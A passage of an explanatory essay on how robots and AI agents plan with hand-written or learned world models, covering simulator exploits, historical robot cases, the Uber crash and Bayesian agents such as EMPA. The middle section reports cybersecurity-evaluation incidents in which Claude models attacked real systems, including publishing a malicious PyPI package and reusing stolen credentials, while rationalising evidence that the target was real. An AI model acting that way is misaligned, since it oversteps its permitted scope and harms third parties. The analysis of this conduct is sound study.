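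Physics simulators, the most familiar case, are world models in which people have hand-coded the laws of motion and the rules for what happens when objects touch. According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), controllers optimised in simulation routinely exploit the differences between simulated and real physics, a problem roboticists were already writing about in 1995.

This could happen in the warehouse if the engineers replaced the simple list of rooms with a simulator that advances time in steps of a tenth of a second and checks for collisions after each step. Suppose the box is 40 centimetres long and the wall is 10 centimetres thick. At 6 metres per second, the box moves 60 centimetres per step, so it can be entirely on one side of the wall at one check and entirely on the other side at the next, and the simulator will register no collision. A planner looking for the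 fastest delivery will then find plans that throw boxes through walls. When the real robot follows one of these plans, the box will hit the wall.

Every line of this simulator could be readable, and its laws of motion could be correct. Reading the code carefully may still not reveal the mistake, because it appears only at speeds its programmers didn't consider. The planner, however, routinely tries strange inputs, so it will expose some bugs before the robot moves, provided that somebody looks at its plans as well as their scores.

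### When more planning makes plans worse

Recent experiments have measured this effect in learned world models. They provide evidence about what happens when an agent searches using an imperfect model, but they don't measure how often hand-written models are wrong.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested a common planning method that samples 300 action sequences per round and uses the 30 with the best predicted results to guide the next round. The researchers ran the current plan in a simulator after every round, which planners normally don't do. On a task that required moving through a door between two rooms, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the model's predicted results kept improving. By round 30, the planner was failing on 52% of the problems it had solved at some point.

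The model's predictions were almost useless for spotting bad plans, because the planner had selected plans whose predictions looked right. Restricting the planner to actions within the range of the training data reduced the loss from 52% to 37%. It made no difference on a task with a robot arm and a cube, because the failing plans combined ordinary actions in ways that the model mispredicted. A second, small network did help. It inferred from the predicted states which movements would have produced them, and penalising plans whose actual movements didn't match raised success on the two-room task to 76%.

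Of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, while the other six lost at most 8%. In an earlier paper, *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) found that planners which follow the model's gradients, adjusting a plan in whatever direction most improves its predicted result, badly exploited the model's errors. The sampling method that Tian and colleagues later studied had almost no such problem, but Agrawal and colleagues measured this on a maze task where Tian and colleagues also found no losses. The sampling method seems to be safe on some tasks and not on others, which helps explain the earlier result.

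There is a theoretical reason to expect trouble from any imperfect model, including a hand-coded one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines a model as exploitable if it ranks some pair of strategies in the wrong order. When the agent can vary its action probabilities continuously, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all strategies correctly or ranks them all equally. The definition is weak, since even a trivial mistake about two nearly identical strategies meets it. A second theorem is more useful because it limits how large the mistakes can be.

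Let δ be the largest error in the model's probabilities for a single step, and let h = 1/(1 − γ) be the effective planning horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter to the agent. If the reward per step is between 0 and 1, the theorem implies that the model and reality can't both prefer opposite strategies by more than

ε = h(h − 1) / (h − 1 + 1/δ)

| Largest error per step, δ | Limit at horizon 10 (total reward at most 10) | Limit at horizon 100 (total reward at most 100) |
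|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8 | 50 |
| 0.10 | 4.7 | 91 |

The warehouse model's success probability for door D2 is off by 0.10 all day, so it belongs in the second row. The table gives worst cases, and a robot with two actions and three rooms would normally do far better. Still, a model that is wrong by at most one percentage point per step gives a fairly strong guarantee over 10 steps and a very weak one over 100. For a given level of accuracy, engineers can make a planner safer by having it plan fewer steps ahead.

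### When people supply the false premise

In four incidents at the AI company Anthropic, a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems during a cybersecurity test after being given false information about its environment. Each test gave the model a fictional scenario and a target machine from which to retrieve a secret. All four prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

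Anthropic's first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), came out in July and covered three of the cases. At the time, Anthropic thought these cases were closer to operational failures, in which Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. Anthropic withdrew this explanation in a longer assessment that September, concluding that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks.

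In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, but fresh copies shown the same outputs without the preceding context were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic also reran parts of the incident with stronger hints that the environment was real, and the model mostly behaved as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

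The false premise explains even less of what Claude Opus 4.7 did. The model recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable and shared the fictional target's name.

These incidents don't test hand-coded planning, because the premise was a sentence in a prompt and the models could question it. One model, an internal research system, spent a long time investigating whether the internet was real, wrongly decided that it was a complete replica, and stopped its attack when it realised its mistake. A planner whose hand-written model contained only exercise machines couldn't have represented any other kind, so it would have treated any machine it reached as part of the exercise, whatever the evidence. But it also couldn't have planned to publish a malicious package unless somebody had included that action in its model.

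## What happened when robots planned with hand-written models?

Robots have planned with hand-written models since the 1960s. When the model didn't match the world, the robot usually stopped or missed its target. In at least one case, the mismatch contributed to a death.

### Shakey and the case against models

Shakey, the Stanford Research Institute robot that ran STRIPS, moved among rooms containing large painted blocks and wedges, which it could drive around or push out of the way. Its model consisted of logical facts about rooms, doors and objects, much like the warehouse robot's. The researchers kept the rooms simple enough for those facts to cover nearly everything that mattered.

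Shakey's designers allowed for actions that failed. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson gave the robot a program that stored, for each point in a plan, the conditions that had to hold for the remaining steps to succeed. After every action, the program looked for the latest point whose conditions held and continued from there. Suppose the warehouse robot pushes the box towards the Hall, but the box catches on the door frame and stays in the Dock while the robot rolls through. The situation matches the start of the plan, so the robot goes back and tries again. If a worker has meanwhile carried the box into the Hall, the robot skips ahead to the last push.

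This method handles failures that the model can describe. It doesn't help if the robot's sensors miss the change or if the box has caught on something the model can't represent.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, objected to planning with hand-written models. In *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), he argued that the hard part of intelligence is deciding which facts about a messy scene matter, and that researchers did this themselves when they wrote the model, leaving the planner only the easy part. He thought a robot should sense its surroundings continuously and use the world as its own model, since the world is always up to date.

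Brooks built robots from layers of simple behaviours. The lowest layer might steer the robot away from nearby objects, and the layer above might make it wander. One of his group's robots, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from desks. Its hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, and its arm pulled back whenever the hand closed on something. Herbert would therefore take a can that a person handed to it, although nobody had programmed it to do so.

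A reflex of this kind would help the packer, because a warehouse robot that stops whenever its bumper touches something doesn't need a concept of a person to avoid pushing harder against her legs. But reflexes alone would never get the box to the Store, because the robot has to drive away from the Store first to fetch it. For this reason, many later robots, including most of those below, combine a planner with fast reactions.

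### A spacecraft with a good model and a bad program

In May 1999 NASA let a planning program called Remote Agent control a spacecraft, Deep Space 1. Engineers had written models of the spacecraft's components, including how each one behaves when it works and when it fails. Remote Agent used these models to plan the spacecraft's activities and diagnose faults.

Remote Agent ran the spacecraft for nearly a day and handled a simulated instrument failure, but then it failed to shut down the ion engine on schedule. According to Space Daily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999), the component that issued commands had stopped, although other parts of the software were still running.

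The cause was a timing error in the program, not a fault in the model of the spacecraft. Remote Agent consisted of several processes that ran at the same time and had to wait for signals from one another. In a typical timing error of this kind, one process checks for a signal, finds none and prepares to wait. If the signal arrives between the check and the wait, the process misses it and may wait forever. When two processes are waiting for each other, neither can continue, which programmers call a deadlock.

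NASA researchers had found five errors like this early in development. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes how they used a model checker, a program that explores the possible orders in which processes can act. The developers acknowledged that testing would have missed these errors. But the researchers first had to translate and simplify the code by hand, which took a lot of work, and they checked only one part of the system. The deadlock in space occurred in a neighbouring part they hadn't checked, and the mistake had the same form as one of the five.

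Space Daily's *Truckin With Hal In Deep Space* reported that the flaw had never appeared during extensive testing on the ground. The team had no time to fix it, but judged the risk of a repeat acceptable and ran a second experiment that Friday with three more simulated failures. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* describes some of them. In one, a sensor gave false readings, and Remote Agent correctly identified the sensor as faulty, not the device it was monitoring. In another, a thruster was stuck off, so the program switched to a different set of thrusters.

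The hand-written model therefore worked, and the failure did no damage. But a spacecraft is unusually easy to model, because engineers have designed every component and there are no pedestrians to account for. The same organisation also chose the failures for the test, so the experiment provides little evidence about faults that the modellers hadn't imagined. It does show that a proof about one part of a planning system doesn't protect the robot from errors in the rest.

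### A pedestrian who kept changing category

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

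Uber's system classified every object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or other. It then predicted the object's path from the places where it had already detected the object and a goal that depended on the category. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would normally receive the goal of continuing along that lane. An object in the "other" category had no goal, so the system assumed that it would stay where it was.

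The system assigned pedestrians no explicit goal unless they were near a crosswalk. It could still extrapolate from someone's speed to predict that they would cross elsewhere, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. Whenever it reclassified an object, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path.

The woman was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and the system never classified her as a pedestrian.

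| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
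| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The sensors detected her in time. But each time the system changed her category, it discarded the evidence that she was moving across the road and used the category's default goal instead. The assumption that an unknown object stays put, which was dangerous on a road, resembles the STRIPS convention that anything missing from an action's lists remains unchanged.

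The delay left the car too little distance to stop. The designers had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly the braking force could build up. Within those limits, a car going 44.6 miles per hour needs about 42 metres to stop. The NTSB's speed readings imply that the car was about 48 metres from the collision point 2.5 seconds before impact, but only about 22 metres away when its software identified the danger.

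Even then, it didn't brake hard. Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so when a situation called for more than the permitted braking, the system waited one second to confirm the hazard or let the operator act. If the permitted braking still couldn't prevent a collision, the car sounded an alarm and began to slow gently, without trying to reduce the force of the impact. Whenever Uber's system was driving, it also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking.

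The operator had been looking down towards her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber's safety culture, including its poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators. The crash is therefore poor evidence that hand-written categories alone cause deaths. Uber knew its model was unfinished and relied on operators to make up for it, but didn't take adequate precautions against their becoming distracted.

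After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its category changes, and stopped holding back the brakes in an emergency. It then ran the recorded sensor data through the new version. Uber told the NTSB that this version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. The new version also included other improvements, so it's unclear from the simulation how much each change helped.

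Unlike the warehouse robot's model, Uber's had a category for pedestrians, but the rules around it made a common human action hard to predict. Someone who checked only the list of categories would have missed the problem.

### A robot that won't move

A robot that brakes for every possible danger can get stuck in a crowd. Pete Trautman and Andreas Krause named this the *freezing robot problem* in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010). When a crowd becomes dense enough, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes pointless detours, even though people walk through the same crowd without difficulty.

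Suppose a robot has to pass ten people and estimates a 5% chance of bumping into each of them. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one collision is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the engineers allow a total risk of 5%, the robot will stay where it is.

Trautman and Krause argued that predicting each person's path more accurately would not address the cause of the problem, because the robot's model leaves out the cooperation that makes crowds passable. The model treats people as moving obstacles that take no notice of the robot. If two people walk side by side towards the robot down a narrow corridor, it will find no gap, even if it knows exactly where they would walk in its absence. In practice, the people and the robot would each move over slightly.

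Trautman and Krause replaced the separate predictions with a single joint prediction for the robot and everyone around it. This prediction gives a low probability to any combination of paths that brings them too close together. In tests using recordings of real pedestrians, a planner with this model did about as well as the pedestrians or better.

In Farquhar and colleagues' safety method, the robot plans as though the packer won't react to it. In the corridor, the same assumption makes the robot freeze. To avoid this, a designer has to let the robot count on people making room, and then decide how to tell a person who politely steps aside from one who jumps out of the way in fear.

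### When somebody changes the rules

In 2019 the US defence research agency DARPA started the SAIL-ON programme to test how AI agents cope when their world changes without warning. The tests used simulated worlds, such as versions of Monopoly, Angry Birds and Minecraft, in which evaluators could change the objects or rules partway through a series of games.

*A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2023) describes HYDRA, a planning agent that started with a hand-written model of each game. HYDRA compared its model's predictions with what happened. If the difference grew too large, it searched for a small change to the model that would explain the observations, then planned with the repaired version.

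Suppose gravity in a game rises from 10 to 12 metres per second squared. The old model predicts that a stone will fall 5 metres in the first second, but it falls 6. The agent can try a gravity of 11, which reduces the error to half a metre, and then 12, which removes it. It needs very little data because its model already includes the effect of gravity on falling, and only one number has to be corrected. People can also read the correction and judge whether it makes sense.

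Piotrowski and colleagues tested this method on a simulated cart balancing a pole and found that it adapted very quickly to some kinds of change. But the agent could only search through the kinds of change its designers had allowed for. If the stones began to fall more slowly whenever a particular bird was nearby, an agent whose model couldn't represent that effect might settle on a value for gravity between the two correct ones, and be wrong whether or not the bird was there. The warehouse engineers made the same mistake when they estimated a single success rate for door D2.

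### Planners against end-to-end networks

Most research on robot arms is now about vision-language-action models, which act without an explicit plan. Several recent studies compare them with planners, and the planners do well when a task requires several steps or careful spatial reasoning.

*TiPToP* (Shen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a modern system, similar to Shakey, that picks up objects and puts them somewhere else. It uses task and motion planning, which combines a search over symbolic steps with a search over physical movements. Neural networks estimate the shape of the scene, generate possible grips for each object and translate the instruction into a goal such as On(crackers, tray). The planner then lists possible sequences of hand-written actions, such as picking up and placing, and searches for grips, positions and movements that avoid collisions. If a drink can blocks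 every grip on the crackers, the short plans fail and the planner finds a longer one that moves the can first.

The researchers compared TiPToP, which used no robot training data, with π0.5-DROID, a vision-language-action model fine-tuned on 350 hours of demonstrations.

| Type of task | TiPToP successes | π0.5-DROID successes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pick and place | 22 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Irrelevant objects nearby | 27 of 45 | 12 of 45 |
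| Instruction needs interpretation | 26 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Several steps | 23 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| Total | 98 of 165 | 55 of 165 |

An outside team ran 75 of these trials on its own robot. TiPToP succeeded 42 times and π0.5-DROID 27 times. TiPToP's lead was larger in the 40 trials its designers ran on their own robot, where it succeeded 28 times and π0.5-DROID 9 times. The two teams used different tasks, so the difference between their results doesn't show that either was biased, but the outside team's figures are safer to rely on.

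Only part of TiPToP's advantage comes from planning. The language model that interprets the instruction also identifies which objects matter, which probably explains much of TiPToP's lead on cluttered scenes and unusual requests. Results on multi-step tasks are better evidence that the planner helps.

The hand-written part of TiPToP represents each object by default as its convex hull, the shape that a tight wrapping would give it. This fills in the inside of a banana's curve, so the planner treats that empty space as occupied. In a simulated task, TiPToP failed all ten attempts to put a banana in a bin, while π0.5-DROID succeeded nine times. The approximation is deliberately cautious, because overestimating an object's size usually makes collisions less likely, but here it made the robot fail at a simple task.

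In a separate set of 173 trials, Shen and colleagues traced all 55 failures to particular parts of the system. Bad grips caused 31, mistaken shapes 13, errors by the language model 6, and the planner's failure to find a plan in time 5. TiPToP looks at the scene only once, before it starts to move, so if an object slips out of its grip, the robot carries out the rest of the plan with an empty hand. Shakey's designers dealt with this kind of problem half a century earlier by checking the world after each action, and Shen and colleagues plan to do something similar.

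Robots without an explicit model can make the same mistake. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, Yu and Qiu (2026) tested four learned systems on a cheap robot arm, which sometimes tried to carry an object it had failed to pick up. In *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, Zhang, Qi and Zheng (2025) saw robots running learned systems narrowly miss their grip, let go too early and lose track of long tasks. These robots watch the world constantly, which Brooks hoped would keep a robot from acting on outdated beliefs, yet they sometimes behave as though a failed step had succeeded.

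The comparison also depends on the network's training data. TiPToP's designers ran it 9,000 times on MolmoSpaces, a benchmark of simulated household tasks. It succeeded in 46.1% of attempts, while the best learned system that hadn't trained on data from the same simulators succeeded in 41.3%. A network that had trained on such data scored 60.1%. TiPToP also had to skip tasks that involved opening and closing things, because nobody had written those actions for it. Adding an action can be fairly quick, though. The researchers added one for wiping a whiteboard in less than a day.

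### Does the structure have to be hand-written?

The Towers of Hanoi puzzle is a hard test of planning. The player has to move a stack of discs to another peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Three discs take at least seven moves and four take at least 15, and a careless move can undo several good ones.

*The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compared a robot using a symbolic planner with two vision-language-action systems on a simulated block puzzle. With three blocks, the planner succeeded in 95% of attempts, against 34% for the better of the other two systems. On a four-block version that none of the systems had trained on, the planner succeeded in 78% of attempts and the other two failed every time.

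Bad planning can't be the only reason for the difference. One of the two vision-language-action systems received a correct list of moves and still failed on four blocks because it couldn't carry out the moves reliably enough.

The system inferred the planner's rules from 50 demonstrations of stacking blocks, with people labelling the transitions between situations. The result therefore supports using explicit rules and search, whether people write the rules or the system learns them.

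Even readable rules may be unnecessary for this puzzle. *Vector-Quantized World Model* (2026) describes a real robot arm that solved the four-disc version, with 100% task progress, by planning with a learned model. The robot collected its own training data by playing with the discs, then combined the short movements it had seen into a complete solution. A robot can evidently plan 15 moves ahead without anyone writing down the rules. The two studies used different robots and conditions, so their percentages don't show which method is better.

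This removes much of the reason to write models by hand if only performance matters. The source of the rules matters more to someone who wants to know what a robot might plan. A person could read and correct the rules in Duggan's planner, whereas a learned model may predict the same moves without providing rules that can be read or corrected in this way.

### Adding hand-written parts to learned robots

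Many researchers now combine the two approaches, using hand-written methods where learned ones fail most often. Choe, Vinodh Sangeetha and colleagues (2026) did this for simulated household robots in *Make Your VLA More Robust Without More Data By Interleaving Motion Planning*. A language model splits each job into steps. A conventional route planner drives the robot from place to place, and a vision-language-action model takes over near the target to handle objects.

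The route planner uses A*, a search method from the 1960s that finds a short path across a map by exploring the most promising routes first. People have to prepare a map with labelled rooms for it, but the robot can search for individual objects itself.

Across 50 tasks, the combination increased average progress by 113% over the vision-language-action model alone, from about 0.08 to about 0.17 on a scale from 0 (no goals achieved) to 1 (all goals achieved). The combined system did better on 31 tasks, equally well on 16 and worse on three. Choe and colleagues attribute the losses to the route planner taking control where the learned model was better, such as when carrying things through narrow doorways. Neither system made any progress on attaching a camera to a tripod, because the hard part was using the hands.

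The researchers also tested the system on a subset of 12 tasks with parts removed. When the learned model did the driving but still received its instructions one step at a time, progress fell by 31%. Removing a much simpler hand-written rule, which isn't a world model, reduced progress more, by 47%. Under this rule, the system waited for a change in the gripper or arm before using a vision-language model to check whether a step was finished. Without it, the system checked every ten seconds and sometimes moved on too early.

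Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) started from a similar problem in *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*. Their vision-language-action model succeeded at 80% of individual skills, but at only 19% of jobs that combined two to 15 skills. Some decline is inevitable. If a job needs seven skills and each works 80% of the time, with no second attempts, the job will succeed about 21% of the time (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21).

The researchers examined all 81 failures in 100 attempts. They attributed 53% to handling objects, 26% to navigation and 21% to planning. In a common navigation failure, the robot reached the right part of the room but stopped where its arm couldn't do the next task. The researchers then added fixes one group at a time, without changing the underlying vision-language-action model.

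| What the researchers had added | Success | Source of the new part |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19% | |
| Task summaries and a visual memory | 29% | AI models write the summaries and choose which past images to recall |
| Repositioning of the robot's base | 40% | Hand-written geometry and A* route planning |
| Correction of the hand's position | 47% | Hand-written geometry |

Hand-written structure therefore accounts for 18 of the 28 percentage points gained, although the split might have been different if the researchers had added the parts in another order. The hand-written parts also rely on learning. Neural networks find the target in the camera image, and the distances at which the robot counts an object as reachable come from successful training runs. People supplied the rule that the robot must be close enough and the method for getting it there.

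The gains held up in other settings. Success rose from 18% to 49% in new rooms with new object positions, and from 5 to 13 out of 20 attempts on a real robot. But Wang and colleagues also tested Xiaomi Robotics 1, a vision-language-action model that does the whole task without these additions, and it succeeded 44% of the time on the original set and 45% on the new one. Other end-to-end models scored between 2% and 15%. Stronger networks may therefore need hand-written geometry much less than the weaker ones it helped.

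These hybrids also restrict the robot's plans much less than TiPToP does. TiPToP's planner can only combine actions that people have defined, so it cannot plan to frighten someone away from a table. In the systems that Choe's and Wang's teams built, a language model decides what to do next and uses the hand-written parts as tools. The language model might predict that a person would move if the robot drove at them, and use the route planner only to find a path to that person.

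## What does hand-coded structure do for Bayesian learning agents?

HYDRA, the game-playing agent, kept one model and repaired it when its predictions failed. A Bayesian agent starts with many possible models, its *hypothesis space*, and gives each one a probability. These starting probabilities are its *prior*. As data arrive, the agent raises the probability of the models that predicted the data well and lowers the probability of the others. The updated probabilities are its *posterior*. People choose the hypothesis space, so the structure they write into it affects how fast the agent learns and what it can never learn.

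### Learning about a new door

Suppose the engineers open a second door, D3, from the Hall into the Store. The robot takes it as settled that a push through D2 succeeds 90% of the time. It considers two hypotheses about D3, that a push always succeeds and that it succeeds half the time, and gives each a prior of 0.5. Bayes' rule then governs how it learns:

P(model | data) ∝ P(data | model) × P(model)

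The probability that D3 always works rises to 2/3 after one successful push and to 8/9 after three. One failure reduces it to zero.

A short-sighted planner would never try D3, because its success rate averaged over the two hypotheses is 75%, which is worse than D2's 90%. A planner that takes future learning into account assigns D3 a higher value. Over 100 pushes, D2 should give 90 successes. Using D3 until the first failure gives 100 successes if D3 is the good kind. If D3 is the bad kind, the first failure comes after two pushes on average, and the robot then returns to D2 and gets about 89 successes in total. The average of the two outcomes is about 95, so D3 is worth trying.

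In their survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015) name this principled way of exploring as one of two main reasons to use Bayesian methods. The other is that people can build in what they already know.

To plan like this exactly, an agent has to treat everything it has seen so far as part of the current state. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) sets out this formulation, in which the resulting plan is the best one given the agent's prior. But the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, so most practical agents approximate it. In *posterior sampling*, also called Thompson sampling, the agent draws one model at random from its posterior, acts for a while as if that model were true, updates the posterior, and draws again. The robot would first try D3 when it drew the hypothesis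 that D3 always works.

### A trillion numbers or 160

With two hypotheses about one door, learning is easy. It becomes hard when the agent has to learn how a whole environment works.

Suppose 20 machines stand in a loop, and each is either running or jammed. Together they have 2²⁰ possible states, or about a million. A table giving the probability of every next state from every current state needs about a trillion entries for each action the agent can take.

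Now suppose the engineers know that a machine's next condition depends only on its own current condition and those of its two neighbours. These three variables have eight possible combinations, so the agent needs eight probabilities per machine, or 160 in total for each action. This is a *factored model*, which splits the state into variables and states which variables affect which:

P(s′ | s, a) = P₁(s′₁ | its causes, a) × P₂(s′₂ | its causes, a) × … × P₂₀(s′₂₀ | its causes, a)

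The structure reduces the data the agent needs by just as much. If all eight combinations are equally common, 800 time steps give the agent about 100 observations for each of the 160 numbers. Without the structure, it would need over a million steps to see every state once.

Osband and Van Roy (2014), in *Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs*, turned this into a guarantee about *regret*, the total reward an agent loses while learning, compared with an agent that knew the best strategy from the start. For an agent that knows nothing about the structure, no algorithm can guarantee a regret below the order of

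√(S × A × T)

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and T the number of time steps. For factored models in which every variable has the same number of values and causes, Osband and Van Roy proved that two algorithms keep regret to about

τ × m × √(J × K × T)

leaving out a constant and logarithmic terms. Here τ is the length of an episode, m the number of variables, K the number of values each can take, and J the number of combinations of each variable's causes. Adding a 21st machine to the loop doubles S and so raises the first expression by 41%. It raises the second by only 5%.

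One of the two algorithms uses posterior sampling. Its guarantee is an average over worlds drawn from the agent's prior, so it applies only if that prior describes the worlds the agent will meet reasonably well. The other algorithm acts on the most optimistic model that the data still allow, and its guarantee holds with high probability in any world with the assumed structure. Neither guarantee covers the time needed to compute a plan, which can be exponential even when the agent knows all 160 numbers.

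Both algorithms also need people to supply the correct structure, meaning the arrows between variables. Later work, such as *Oracle-Efficient Regret Minimization in Factored MDPs with Unknown Structure* (2020), addresses the case where the agent doesn't know the structure. Suppose machines 3 and 17 share a fuse that nobody mentioned to the modellers. The assumed structure speeds up the agent's learning, but it also prevents the agent from connecting the two machines. However much data the agent collects, it will treat the resulting jams at machine 17 as chance and average over them. If the model also has no arrow from the agent's handling of machine 3 to machine 17, the agent can't plan to stop machine 17 by overloading machine 3.

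### EMPA, an agent that infers the rules of video games

The most ambitious test of built-in structure in a Bayesian agent is EMPA, the Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent. In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) wanted to explain how people learn a new video game in minutes when neural networks need tens or hundreds of hours. They suspected that people start with useful assumptions, such as that the world contains objects, that some objects pursue goals, and that objects affect each other by touching, so they built these assumptions into EMPA.

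EMPA's hypotheses are short programs in the Video Game Description Language (VGDL), which other researchers had designed for describing simple games. In the game Zelda, for example, the player has to collect a key and reach a door without touching the roaming creatures. Leaving out the player's sword, a model of it might look like this:

```
Objects
  White     the player
  Orange    moves at random
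  Green     stays still
  Blue      stays still

Interactions, on contact
  White and Orange                            White disappears
  White and Green                             White collects Green
  White and Blue, if White holds a Green      Blue disappears

End of the game
  Win when no Blue is left
  Lose when no White is left
```

People fixed the kinds of statement that can appear in such a program. An object can stay still, move at random, fly in a straight line, or chase or avoid another type of object. Two objects can affect each other only when they touch, and only in one of 14 ways, such as pushing, destroying or teleporting. A game ends when the number of objects of some type reaches zero. EMPA has to work out which statements are true of the game it is playing. With only ten types of object, there are more than 10³⁷ possible programs.

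EMPA can search this enormous space because the parts are separate, as in the factored model of the machines. It learns the motion of each object type separately from the effects of collisions between types. Suppose an orange square moves one step to the right three times in a row. An object that flies straight at that speed would do this with certainty, while a random mover, which has five options at each step, would do it with probability (1/5)³, or 1/125. If the two hypotheses started out equally likely, the first is now 125 times as likely as the second.

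As a shortcut, EMPA keeps only the most probable set of collision rules. When a collision has an unexpected result, EMPA adds the smallest condition that would explain it, such as a door opening only for a player who holds a key.

EMPA explores by making objects collide. Its hypotheses assume that two types of object always interact in the same way, so one collision shows most of how they interact, and EMPA plans to cause a collision between every pair of types it hasn't yet seen touch. In Zelda, it first waits a few steps to see how the creatures move. It then touches one object of each type and learns that walls block it and creatures kill it. When it picks up the key, it tests everything again, in case the key has changed the rules, and finds that touching the door now wins the level. On the next level it goes straight for the key and then the door.

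In a game, an agent that explores this way loses only a few lives. In the warehouse, the packer would be an unfamiliar type of object, and an agent that explored as EMPA does would plan to drive into her once to see what happens. EMPA also has a second exploratory goal: when it learns that a type of object can disappear, it tries to remove every object of that type to find out whether that ends the game. Its hand-written exploration goals lead to such plans, and its hand-written concepts don't prevent them.

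To plan, EMPA runs its most probable program as a simulator and searches through the futures that different key presses would produce. Winning is usually many steps away, so the planner also rewards partial progress. If a game ends when all the diamonds are gone, each collected diamond counts as a subgoal, and each step towards the nearest one earns a smaller reward. The planner discards imagined states that contain nothing new. It replans when the player isn't where it predicted or when a dangerous object is unexpectedly close.

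### How fast EMPA learned, and what that required

Tsividis and colleagues tested EMPA on 90 games, which they made by modifying 27 basic ones. Each had four to six levels. They also recruited 300 people, 20 for each game. Every object appeared as a plain coloured block, so nobody could recognise a key or a monster.

The researchers scored learning efficiency by multiplying the share of levels won by the number of levels won per step. EMPA scored higher than people on about two-thirds of the 90 games, and its score was within a factor of ten of theirs on 79 of them.

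The main comparison was with DDQN, a neural network that has no world model and learns by trial and error how good each action is. DDQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In the puzzle game Bait, EMPA solved all five levels in under 1,000 steps. DDQN needed 250,000 steps for the first two levels and hadn't solved the third after a million. Rainbow, a more advanced network, did no better than DDQN on average.

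These figures exaggerate the advantage of hand-coded structure over neural networks in general. EMPA received a list of objects and their positions, while DDQN worked from images. The researchers also told EMPA which object it controlled and which ones were walls, and allowed its planner up to 24 hours per game. They said they didn't regard the networks as serious rivals, since the networks weren't designed to learn from so little experience.

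When the researchers removed parts of EMPA, they found that a good modelling language wasn't enough. One version pursued only winning and made occasional random moves instead of exploring deliberately. It failed badly on games where the player must do several things in the right order to win. Removing subgoals or other planning aids left EMPA unable to win any level of some games. Several of the reduced versions failed about as often as DDQN, although they could still represent the rules. The complete EMPA also had trouble with a few puzzles. On two of them, Sokoban and a version of Boulder Dash, at most two of its ten runs scored above zero.

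The main qualification is that all 90 games were written in VGDL, the same language EMPA uses for its hypotheses, so the true rules were almost always in its hypothesis space or very close to it. Tsividis and colleagues left open whether the approach would work in a world that VGDL describes less well.

Results from a few of the games suggest that a gap in the model doesn't hurt performance when the best actions are the same with or without the missing fact. In Avoidgeorge, for example, the player wins by surviving for 500 steps, which EMPA's rules for how a game ends can't express. EMPA still learned about as fast as people, presumably because it could represent losing, and a player who keeps avoiding defeat will eventually win.

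### Language models catch up

People no longer need to build in notions like these to get fast learning. In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave VGDL games to eight language models that reason step by step before each move. The models received the objects' colours and positions as text, along with general hints about how grid games work, but not the rules.

| Player | Levels solved |
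|---|---|
| People | 75% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, the best language model | 65% |
| EMPA | 64% |
| DDQN | 28% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, the weakest language model | 11% |

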